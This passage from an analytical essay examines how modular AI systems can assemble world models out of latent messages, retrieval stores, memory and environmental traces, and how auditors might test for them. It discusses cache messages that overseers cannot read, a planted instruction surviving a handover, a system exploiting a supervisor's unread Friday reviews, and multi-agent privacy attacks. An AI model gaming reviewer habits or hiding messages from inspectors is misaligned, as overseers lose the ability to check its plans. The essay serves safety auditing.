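Combining the caches raised the Receiver's average accuracy by 9.6 to 11.9 points with each of three Sharers. Accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the Sharer wrote its analysis as text, and answers arrived 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing, the Sharer took about 1.3 seconds to write its analysis, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

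Only part of this gain came from information that the Receiver lacked. Fu and colleagues also trained a Receiver with no Sharer, which averaged 41.5 per cent over four benchmarks. The average was 46.4 per cent when the Sharer was a copy of the Receiver and 48.0 per cent when it was a different model. About three quarters of the improvement therefore appeared even when the Sharer contained no information that the Receiver lacked.

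One of the Sharers had not learned to follow instructions and scored only 2.2 per cent on a multiple-choice science test by itself. When the Receiver used this Sharer's cache, its own score rose from 39.2 to 53.2 per cent. Anyone judging the Sharer by its answers would have rated it almost useless, although the Receiver did considerably better with its cache.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that capacity is a poor guide in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They first let the solver work with the full cache and recorded its hidden states. They then gave it the cache from one layer at a time, made it follow the same sequence of tokens, and measured how far its hidden states moved from the recorded ones. After that, the models sent only the cache from the layer that caused the smallest change.

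Discarding the other layers made the messages 28 to 36 times smaller. Accuracy did not suffer, and in the best case it was 23.3 points higher than with the better of two earlier latent methods. The new system also changed how the models reason between messages, so the discarded layers may not explain the whole gain. Even so, most of what the earlier systems sent was evidently unnecessary.

### What people can no longer read

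A log of text messages is also a record that people can check. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 latent methods, calls this the decisive advantage of natural language. A latent message is a long list of numbers that people need special tools to interpret. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee a system, and latent messages for intermediate exchanges between closely linked models. But in a modular system, facts held by different modules are likely to be combined in those intermediate exchanges. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy by exposing less of the content, but this would also hide the content from inspectors.

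Latent messages can also preserve information that text tends to lose. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) inserted an instruction to answer in Chinese into long documents, then passed the documents between copies of a model. When the instruction was in the middle of the document, the receiver followed it 15.6 per cent of the time with text and 73.3 per cent with the cache.

In a second test, the researchers took 100 mathematics problems that the model had solved and mixed 25 irrelevant sentences into its reasoning before passing it on. The receiver solved 40 per cent of the problems with text and 77 per cent with the cache.

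Jin and colleagues present both results as advantages, and they are advantages for an honest team. But the first result also means that an instruction planted by an attacker might be more likely to survive the handover, and no human supervisor could read the message containing it. Their method works only between copies of the same model.

### Codes that modules learn for themselves

Modules can also develop a code of their own through training. Tadahiro Taniguchi's theory of *collective predictive coding* explains how a group could agree on symbols without a teacher. Suppose two agents observe the same object from different sides, and call their observations x₁ and x₂. A good symbol m for the object is one that makes both observations likely:

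p(m given x₁ and x₂) ∝ p(m) × p(x₁ given m) × p(x₂ given m).

Neither agent can calculate this, because each has only one of the observations. They can still reach it by playing a naming game. The first agent proposes a symbol at random, favouring those that fit x₁. The second compares how likely x₂ is under the proposed symbol and under the current one. It accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, p(x₂ given new symbol) / p(x₂ given current symbol)).

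For example, if x₂ is a third as likely under the new symbol as under the current one, the second agent accepts the new symbol one time in three. Over many rounds, the agents use each symbol as often as the first formula requires, although neither has seen the other's observation.

Taniguchi and colleagues describe a shared language as a collective world model. The naming game supports a limited version of this claim. The agreed symbol depends on both agents' observations, but it can't be used to predict anything without the probabilities that link it to what an agent would observe. Each agent has these probabilities only for its own view. Recovering everything the symbol implies about the object therefore takes the symbol and both agents, which together meet the definition of a distributed model.

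*Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) tested a related method on small networks that learned from scratch. In one game, the first agent sees which of 16 cells contains a reward but cannot move. The second agent can move and dig but sees only its own position. Each agent learns to predict its own observations using the other's messages. Only the second agent earns rewards, so the first is not rewarded for helping.

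The second agent's typical score was 0.48 without messages, 39.85 with them, and 53.63 when the agents shared their observations directly. The score of 39.85 came from messages of four symbols, each from a set of five, which can carry about 9.3 bits. With a single symbol from a set of 20, which can carry about 4.3 bits, the score fell to 19.72. Both formats could encode the location, since identifying one of 16 cells takes 4 bits, but the agents used the four-symbol format much more effectively.

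In a second game, an object falls down a grid, passing out of sight in one row, and the moving agent has to be under it before it lands. The score was 28.53 with messages and 5.93 without. An older method, whose messages depend only on what the sender sees at that moment, scored 5.52, so the useful messages must have drawn on what the sender remembered.

Because these networks were not language models, they had no earlier knowledge of the games. But the designers gave every agent its own world model, so the results don't show what would happen with modules that have none. Takayama and colleagues did not analyse what the messages meant. An inspector would see only a stream of symbols and would have to compare many of them with events in the game to learn their meaning.

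### Facts that stay scattered

The designers of all these systems built the exchange of information into the procedure. When language models can select which information to exchange, important facts often go unshared. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called HiddenBench.

The benchmark uses a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. Each member of a group receives shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and facts that nobody else has. The group has distributed knowledge of the right answer from the start, but no member knows it individually. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

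In one task, four language models have to choose where to send people in an emergency. The shared facts favour East Town, which has shelter and volunteers, and West City, where hotels are ready. They count against North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each model also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
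- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts, both about the river, together imply that the bridge will flood, though neither is alarming on its own. The last two together imply that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had the language model GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only one group member's share. They then tested 15 models, running groups of each model ten times on every task.

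After discussion, the groups of models chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single model with all the facts. The best groups, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups. One version of GPT-5 scored 75 percentage points lower in groups than it did alone with all the facts.

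People have the same difficulty. On the three tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, they compared human groups with groups of GPT-4.1:

| Correct answers, in per cent | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With partial facts, before discussion | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| With partial facts, after discussion | 38.5 | 23.3 |
| With all the facts, no discussion | 60.4 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

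To find out where the groups went wrong, Li, Naito and Shirado made every model reveal all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The models could therefore combine the facts once they had them. The groups had gone wrong because the models didn't mention their own facts or ask for anyone else's, and agreed too early on the answer that the shared facts favoured.

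Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8 per cent after 5 rounds to 23.3 per cent after 15, then fell to 13.3 per cent after 20. Hutchins had also found that more communication was not always better in simulated communities of simple neural networks. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 34.8 points in groups of three but 0.6 points in groups of seven, although the researchers tested just a few tasks at most group sizes.

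Telling the models to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 46.7 per cent. A simple procedure worked better. For two rounds, each model had to state one or two facts relevant to the decision and give a reason the leading answer might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3 to 72.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

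A designer who wants facts to stay apart therefore has little reason to rely on the figure of 30.1 per cent. The models date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones, and a small change in procedure removed most of the failure. The tasks are also unusually hard in one respect, because the shared facts point to a wrong answer. In ordinary work the shared facts may not favour any answer, and a group would then have less reason to decide early.

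### An orchestrator that only runs the discussion

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that steers the discussion but never answers the question or supplies evidence. After each message, every model assigns a probability to each answer. The system reduces the state of the discussion to six numbers, which measure uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length and premature agreement.

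The controller then chooses one of four interventions. It can prompt a model to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or add a fact missing from the discussion, or it can prompt a model that has contributed less than the others. The simplest version uses fixed thresholds. For example, if the group's confidence is high but little new evidence has appeared, the controller prompts a model to challenge the leading answer.

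Across 12 models on HiddenBench, this simple controller raised average accuracy from 26 per cent, when the models took turns in a fixed order, to 83 per cent. It did slightly better than a version in which a language model chose the interventions. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the controller matched or beat a model that had all the facts from the start.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Consilience uses a lot of extra computation to try out possible interventions on copies of the discussion before committing to one, and because the models with all the facts did not discuss them. Still, the advantage over turn-taking is too large to dismiss on these grounds. When Babu and colleagues removed one intervention at a time, accuracy fell most without the one that calls on models that have said little. This fits the finding that the groups' main problem was getting facts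 shared.

The simple controller's rules set thresholds for disagreement and repetition but contain nothing about rivers, tunnels or fires. The controller never has a model of the emergency, yet adding it makes the group much more likely to assemble one. A system that has failed to combine its facts in every test could therefore start doing so after an update to an orchestrator that has no information about the subject.

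## Retrieved context, shared memory and models of people

A system that saves facts can still combine them months after its modules failed to do so in a discussion. Besides the orchestrator's working record, most modular systems keep logs, databases, document collections or notes on earlier jobs. An inspector may examine a module on Monday and find that it lacks a fact, but on Tuesday the module may read that fact from one of these stores, use it for one decision and keep no copy.

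### How retrieval works

*Retrieved context* is text or data that a system fetches from a store and places in a module's input while the system runs. With a language model, this usually takes four steps:

1. In advance, a program splits documents into passages, and a small network turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
2. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector too.
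3. A search program compares this vector with the stored ones and picks the best matches.
4. The system copies the matching passages into the language model's input, next to the question.

If every vector has length 1, the usual score for a question and a passage is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A question with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 against a passage with the vector (0.6, 0.8), and 0 against one with the vector (0.6, −0.8). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. A database can do the matching without a neural network, by returning every row that meets certain conditions.

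*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes how several systems since 2020 have moved knowledge out of models' weights and into external stores, which engineers can update without retraining the models. One of these systems, RETRO, used a large store to match the performance of models with more parameters. *Search From the Start* (2026) goes further by training a language model from the outset to search for information it lacks and to base its text on the passages it finds. As a system relies more on retrieval, testing the model's weights reveals less about the information the system can use.

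### A log and a routine that counts

Suppose both switch readers in the dispatch system fail on a Friday afternoon. The orchestrator must use the longer road and decide whether to send one vehicle or two. It has a general counting routine that takes a table, some conditions and a column of yes-or-no results, and returns the share of matching rows that contain "yes".

The orchestrator gives the routine the log, the conditions "longer road" and "Friday afternoon", and the column that records arrivals. The routine finds 50 trips, 40 of which arrived:

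estimated probability = 40/50 = 0.8

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.06

The standard error measures how far an estimate like this typically is from the true rate. Here the true rate is probably between 0.69 and 0.91. If vehicles fail independently, sending two raises the chance that at least one arrives to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The orchestrator can now compare the effects of two actions, so it has a small transition model of the kind that Richens and colleagues recover from capable agents.

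The log and the routine produce the estimate only when used together. The log lists past trips but contains no predictions. The routine could equally count defective light bulbs, because it contains nothing about roads or bridges.

This is a distributed model in the strict sense if the inspector allows only looking up single entries, because then neither the log nor the routine contains the model. If counting is also simple enough to allow, anyone can work out the success rate from the log, so the log alone contains the model. In both cases, the practical risk is that auditors who class the log as a record and the routine as a tool will overlook what the two can do together.

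The model also improves without training as matching trips accumulate, and after 200 of them the standard error falls to about 0.03. Narrower conditions match fewer trips and so increase the error. With ten trips on rainy Fridays, it would be about 0.13. The estimate can still mislead if past dispatchers used the longer road only in certain weather, as in the earlier storm example.

### Knowledge missing from a model's weights

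Language models can do much more with retrieved text than count rows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can draw on such text for knowledge that their training left out. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. For safety, the tests used less dangerous knowledge as a proxy for knowledge of those threats.

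The filter began with a list of keywords. The strict version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A looser version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the final phase. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, including one that used unfiltered data for comparison.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and had little effect on their other abilities. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

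The team then used another language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. In the "closed-book" test, a model received only the question, while in the "open-book" test it also received the abstract containing the answer. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, one of the research groups involved, reports that the filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test.

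This is strong evidence that a module can use a fact it lacks as soon as a store supplies it. But the open-book test amounts to perfect retrieval, because the input always included the right passage and nothing that contradicted it. The questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. And the filtered models had learned plenty of ordinary biology, so they could understand the particular facts they lacked, whereas a route solver couldn't use the same abstracts at all.

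Missing concepts may be harder to make up for with retrieved text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical text from the training data of language models, which then scored near chance on medical exams. When a prompt contained medical terms, the models produced more such terms but almost always misused them. The prompts did not include passages with the answers, so this did not test retrieval, but it suggests that a few retrieved words are of little use to a module that lacks the concepts behind them.

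Having all the facts in one module may not be enough either. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that answered questions about single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance when a question required combining two or three. Those facts were in the models' weights. In the HiddenBench experiments, language models combined facts well once every fact was in their context. This contrast suggests that retrieval may put facts in a form that a module can combine, as well as supplying facts it lacks, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

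Retrieval can help even with documents that a model was trained on. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found substantial gains from letting language models search their own training data. A model's poor score without retrieval is therefore weak evidence about what a system can do with retrieval, even if the system searches only the model's training data.

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a second defence, *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down on a chosen subject. Filtered models with this defence were less likely to answer correctly, even when given the abstract. No defence worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

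These results also have a constructive use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. The safety of that arrangement would depend on who can access the database, which evaluators cannot determine by testing the model.

### Maps that form from the context

Retrieved data is easy to use when it contains the answer, but it may contain only indirect evidence of a structure. For example, a list of the junctions a vehicle passed is indirect evidence of a street map. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) studied whether a language model forms an internal map from such a list.

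In one experiment, 16 common words, such as "apple" and "sand", were arranged at random on a four-by-four grid. A list was made by starting from one word, repeatedly moving to a random neighbour and recording each word reached. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was then given the list without a description of the grid.

To measure how well the model's hidden states matched the grid, they calculated

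E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The sum is small when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It would also be small if every word had the same hidden state, but the researchers ruled this out. When they plotted the states along the two directions in which they varied most, the grid appeared.

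The match improved abruptly once the list was long enough, and the model's ability to name a valid next word rose soon afterwards. This accuracy rose slowly at first and then fast, which a simpler explanation, that the model was repeating pairs of neighbours it had already seen, could not account for. Accuracy from copying would follow a different curve, based on the chance that a given word has already appeared. If words appear at random, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in a list of length l is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, where n is the number of words. For 25 words and a list of 50, that is 0.87.

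The context did not erase what the model had learned in training. When Park and colleagues used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the ordinary weekly cycle still dominated the hidden states. The scrambled order appeared only in weaker directions, so looking only at the strongest pattern would have missed it.

Models can form a map from their context and still struggle to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed each list with pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two steps down", then asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models that had formed internal maps were right only about 40 per cent of the time on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and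 colleagues call the unused maps "inert".

Versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. These models date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones, so the result is weak evidence about what today's systems can do.

A September 2026 follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues), got models to use their maps by putting up to 32 solved examples before the problem. Each example had its own list of words, arranged differently on the grid, so none revealed the map for the final problem. The examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families.

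Probes recovered the map equally well with and without solved examples in the prompt. To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed the few directions in the hidden states that carried it, then removed the same number of unrelated directions for comparison. Relative to this comparison, removing the map did more damage when the prompt included the examples, so the examples had made the models depend more on a map that was already there. The team adds that this explains only part of the improvement, since the examples also taught shortcuts such as ruling out candidates.

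For a modular system, this means that a memory store can supply a world model or prompt a module to use one it already has. A system that retrieves completed jobs as examples might start using a structure that it had not used in any earlier test, even though no module has changed. If investigators find that a language model does not use a map, that result applies only to the prompts they tried.

### Where current agents keep the pieces

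Facts about the world and records of past jobs are only part of what an agent needs in order to act. Upreti and colleagues list seven components of a world model, including the self-model, and judge the state of each in current language-model agents:

| Component | What it covers | Its state in current agents |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the world | Implicit in the weights and partly unreliable |
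| Tool and action model | What each tool needs, does and how reliably | Descriptions in ordinary language |
| Environment dynamics | How the surroundings respond to actions | Based on what tools return |
| Self-model | Abilities, limits of knowledge, uncertainty | Fragmentary, with confidence for single steps |
| Model of other agents | Users, other agents, adversaries | Implicit and partial |
| Task model | The intended goal as opposed to the literal request | Rebuilt at each call to the language model |
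| Causal model | What would happen if something were different | Largely absent |

The table is based on expert judgement, not an experiment. Its categories also overlap, as Upreti and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a description of what a tool does is a small causal model.

Someone inspecting an agent may find little of its world model in the language model's weights. Tool descriptions are in a configuration file, and the agent gets information about its surroundings only when a tool returns something. The agent reconstructs its model of the task for each call, so that model may exist for only a few seconds at a time.

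Upreti and colleagues describe a cycle in which, at each step, an agent copies the relevant fragments of its stored world model into a temporary working version, reasons with it, and writes any corrections back. They add that current agents often make these corrections badly, and may paraphrase a tool's result so that it appears to agree with an earlier mistake. A distributed model can therefore contain contradictions that are not visible in any single store.

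### A model of a person from separate records

In the table, the model of other agents covers users and adversaries. A system can acquire such a model from records that were never meant to describe anyone. Suppose the dispatch company requires a supervisor to approve unusual delivery plans, each of which comes with a safety report. The system has three tables:

- The approvals table lists each plan's number, the time of the decision and whether the supervisor approved it.
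- The staff roster lists who was on duty at each time.
- The file server's log lists which safety reports someone opened before the decision.

The roster identifies the supervisor behind each decision, and the plan numbers link decisions to reports. Once a program has joined the tables, the counting routine might find that one supervisor approved 45 of 50 plans without opening the report on Fridays, but only 10 of 50 on other days. The system can then predict how closely this supervisor will check a plan based on when it arrives.

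No table contains that information on its own. The approvals table does not show whether anyone read the reports, and the file log does not show who was on duty. The joined result is still a model of people, because it predicts what a particular person will do. It need not include her reasons, mood or anything else about her psychology.

The system can use its model of the supervisor without any intent to deceive. A rule that submits plans when approvals have been quickest could shift more of them to Fridays, when reports go unread and so take less time. The plans would then pass more easily because of the supervisor's habits. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to prevent this weakness in audits by excluding models of people.

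Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied the same process as a threat to privacy. In one of their examples, three language models each hold a different table. One links customer numbers to names, another links the numbers to purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. Together, but not individually, the tables reveal that a man named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart.

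The researchers built 119 scenarios, which covered both sensitive conclusions like this one and harmless conclusions that a legitimate user might want. In each, a language model acting as the attacker questioned the guards one at a time. Patil and colleagues tested several defences, including these three:

- The guards reasoned step by step about each question, using only their own table.
- Each guard also estimated what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out.
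- The guards shared their histories of questions and answers and voted on each request, and a single objection was enough to block it.

The table gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely, followed by the percentage of harmless ones in which the questioner succeeded:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
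| Estimating the questioner's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Shared history and vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Another defence gave each guard a list of sensitive combinations and a history of past questions. GPT-5 then blocked 92.1 per cent of the sensitive scenarios, but Qwen blocked only 29.8 per cent, no better than before. The weaker model was given information that could have exposed the attack but did not use it effectively.

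Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask, intending the results as an approximate upper limit on leakage from an attacker who plans well. The figures therefore overstate leakage to an outsider who has to discover the plan. In a modular system, though, programmers often write the plan themselves, as an ordinary query that joins several tables.

The successful defences create a problem for anyone who wants a system without models of people. Guards that estimate a questioner's knowledge and aims are modelling a person (or another AI system acting as one). The designers made the system less likely to assemble a model of John by having its parts model whoever was asking about him. The defence that shares histories instead lets each guard see more of the joint state, so that it can notice a pattern it could not see from its own table and conversation.

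Blocking a question also does not remove the information needed to answer it. The three tables still determine the conclusion about John, and a program that can read them directly can reach that conclusion without going through the guards.

An assistant with long-term memory routinely gathers this kind of material about its user. Upreti and colleagues describe systems that keep memories in searchable stores of vectors, or that periodically reflect on a stream of saved events. A user might mention an early train in one conversation, a new school in another and a change of doctor in a third. If the assistant retrieves these notes together, they could support a good guess that the user has moved house, even though the user never said so.

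Such an assistant may be less consistent than this suggests. Upreti and colleagues judge that retrieval, saved memories and the current conversation each cover only part of what an agent needs to keep track of a person over time. An agent may retrieve an old address and miss the note that replaced it. A partly outdated model of a person can still be harmful, because it can be accurate about the habit that matters.

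Some designs summarise saved conversations into a profile, which puts a model of the user in one place where an inspector can read it and the user can correct it. A system that keeps only the saved conversations has no such profile, but it can assemble much of the same information when a question requires it. A rule against stored profiles would therefore favour the design that is harder to inspect.

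### Otto's notebook and the boundary of the system

So far we have treated logs and libraries as part of the system. A designer might object that the system only consults them, as a driver consults a road atlas, and still has no model of its own.

Philosophers have debated the same boundary for people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

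Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his behaviour as Inga's memory guides hers. They limit this claim to sources like Otto's notebook, which he always has at hand, can consult easily and trusts automatically, and whose entries he accepted when he wrote them down.

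The dispatch log nearly meets these conditions. It is always available, the orchestrator uses its entries without checking them, and the system itself recorded them. A website the system has visited once would not meet them.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. They also argue that marks in a notebook have only the meaning people give them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Robert Rupert objects that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as the way old associations interfere with learning new ones. He thinks it is simpler to describe Otto as a person who relies heavily on a tool.

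These objections may well be right about belief, but they do not support the argument from modules, which is about what a system can do, not about minds. A store matters to a safety inspection if its contents can affect what the system does. Someone who wants to know where Otto will go next has good reason to read his notebook, whether or not it is part of his mind.

By this standard, the joint state of a system with unrestricted browsing includes most of the public web. The standard is far too broad for defining a mind, but it is right for an audit because a single search may supply the missing fact. Designers may prefer to treat the web as an input, but that would not reduce their work, because they would still have to show what the web could supply.

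The choice also affects how far a designer can rely on Drexler's principle about components and information. A company can keep psychology out of a route planner's training data and database, but it can no longer guarantee that the planner lacks this information once someone connects it to a search engine.

### Traces left in the environment

A store can also be outside a computer. Ants mark their routes with scent, and other ants follow the strongest trails, so the ground holds information that no individual ant has. Biologists call this kind of coordination *stigmergy*. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes such traces as a shared memory and discusses how groups of language-model agents could use similar ones.

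Suppose small delivery robots leave a drop of fading paint at the start of each road that they get through. At every junction, they usually take the road with the most paint, and occasionally try another. Half of the paint fades each day. If ten robots a day get through on the river road, the paint level after each day's traffic settles at

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20.

The paint level on a hill road that four robots a day get through settles at 8. If a landslide then blocks the river road, the paint there falls to 10 after one day and 5 after two. This is below the hill road's level, so most robots start going over the hill. Each robot only compares paint levels and keeps no record of any road, and the map of which roads have recently been usable is in the paint on the ground.

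An inspector who took every robot apart would not find this map. Someone standing at the junction could see the paint but might not recognise it as a record of success rates. The robots combine their information without sending each other messages, so a complete log of their communications would be empty.

Groups of software agents leave traces in shared files. Najarro and colleagues describe agents that write tools and instructions for others to use and recombine. An agent might also leave a comment in a program to warn later agents not to run a certain test, or a note that a particular reviewer rejects long proposals. The note adds to a model of the reviewer that any later agent can read.

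Najarro and colleagues think such groups are unusually easy to study, because their members communicate in ordinary language and researchers can read and edit the traces they leave. Their paper proposes a research programme but does not measure how much researchers can learn from these traces. Agents can also coordinate through marks that contain no words, such as the number of files in a folder or the order of tasks in a queue.

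Traces of either kind weaken Drexler's precaution of restoring each specialist to a saved state between tasks. Restoring the robots' software every night would leave the paint on the roads, and the robots would follow it again the next morning.

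## Testing the assembled system by changing its parts

An investigator who suspects that the delivery robots use paint on the roads to find their way can wash it off one night and watch the robots the next morning. If they then choose roads at random, they were relying on the paint. The same test works on any assembled system. The investigator changes one part, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the system acts differently. Competence at many goals can show that a system has a model, and changing its parts can also show where the model is.

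Four tests of this kind can distinguish three possible designs of the dispatch system. In the *comparing design*, the orchestrator compares the two switch reports and so uses a distributed model of the bridge. In the *north-only design*, the orchestrator takes the bridge whenever the north switch is up and ignores the south switch. In the *camera design*, a camera module detects whether the bridge is passable, so one module has the whole model and the orchestrator ignores the switches.

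### Comparing the whole with its parts

The investigator starts by scoring the assembled system, its best single module, and a module that receives all the inputs. The correct choice is to take the bridge if it is passable and avoid it otherwise. Either switch reader alone is right 50 per cent of the time, and a module that receives both reports is always right. The comparing design should score 100 per cent and the north-only design 50 per cent. The camera design also scores 100 per cent, but it doesn't need a distributed model to do so, because its camera module alone gets the same score.

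Testing single modules may not be enough. If a bridge opened only when an odd number of three switches were up, reports on any two switches would still leave the chance that it was open at 50 per cent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that three pieces of evidence can settle a question even when any two of them are useless. The fairest comparison is therefore between the whole system and the best incomplete group of modules.

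A gain over the parts doesn't prove that the whole has a model. Suppose the investigator counts deliveries instead of correct choices. A system that always tries the bridge and turns back when it is blocked will deliver every parcel by making extra attempts, without any advance information about the bridge.

Published comparisons often let the team make more model calls than the lone model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of language-model teams, many of which compared a team that made many calls with a single answer from one model. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared when the lone model could answer several times. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and five debating agents were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the agents' first answers, before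 any debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. *PACE* therefore credits a gain to communication only if the team beats non-communicating models that used at least as many resources.

Other studies found no advantage for teams. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, report that single agents matched or beat teams given the same reasoning budget. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a team that used two to three times as much computation as a single agent only tied with it, at 0.739 each. These ties are not evidence against distributed world models, because the single agent has the whole problem in front of it. A team that combined its scattered facts perfectly would also tie with a module that had all of them.

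Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest a similar comparison for recognising general intelligence that arises in a network of agents. They would look for tasks that the network solves routinely and no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. Requiring routine success helps to exclude luck, since a system that guesses would get ten bridge choices right in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups can do, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable groups that exchange a lot of information.

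These criteria are good reasons to investigate a network but weak evidence of a distributed world model. In the example that accompanies them, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse them. The team can produce a financial report that no single agent could, simply because each has a different tool.

### Swapping messages

For the next test, the investigator records one run with both switches up and another with both down. All three designs choose the bridge in the first run. The investigator then repeats that run but replaces one or both reports with those from the second, just before they reach the orchestrator:

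| Reports replaced | Comparing design | North-only design | Camera design |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Longer road | Longer road | Bridge |
| South | Longer road | Bridge | Bridge |
| Both | Bridge | Longer road | Bridge |

Swapping only the north report would not distinguish the comparing design from the north-only design. The other two swaps do.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a test like this on LatentMAS, in which copies of a language model pass on their key-value caches. The sender read a list pairing four invented names with invented code words. The receiver had to say which name went with a given code word, without seeing the list. With the right cache, one model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from an irrelevant list, it scored 23 to 25 per cent, about the same as guessing. With the cache from another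 question, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the answer to that question. The receiver was using a fact that only the sender had, though as a language model it could already understand lists and questions.

Cheng and colleagues got a very different result from Cache-to-Cache, which converts one model's cache for use by another. The receiver answered 114 to 117 of 500 questions correctly with the right cache, 104 to 126 with the wrong one, and nearly all of them when the list was in its own prompt. Cache-to-Cache had improved scores on ordinary benchmarks, but this test showed no sign that the sender's private facts reached the receiver.

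In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) divided a task more evenly between two diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole passage. One agent knew which of ten codes it needed, and the other had the table of codes. They found the right code every time when they could exchange latent messages in both directions, and 9.8 per cent of the time without messages. When the researchers changed the entry in the table, the answer always changed to match.

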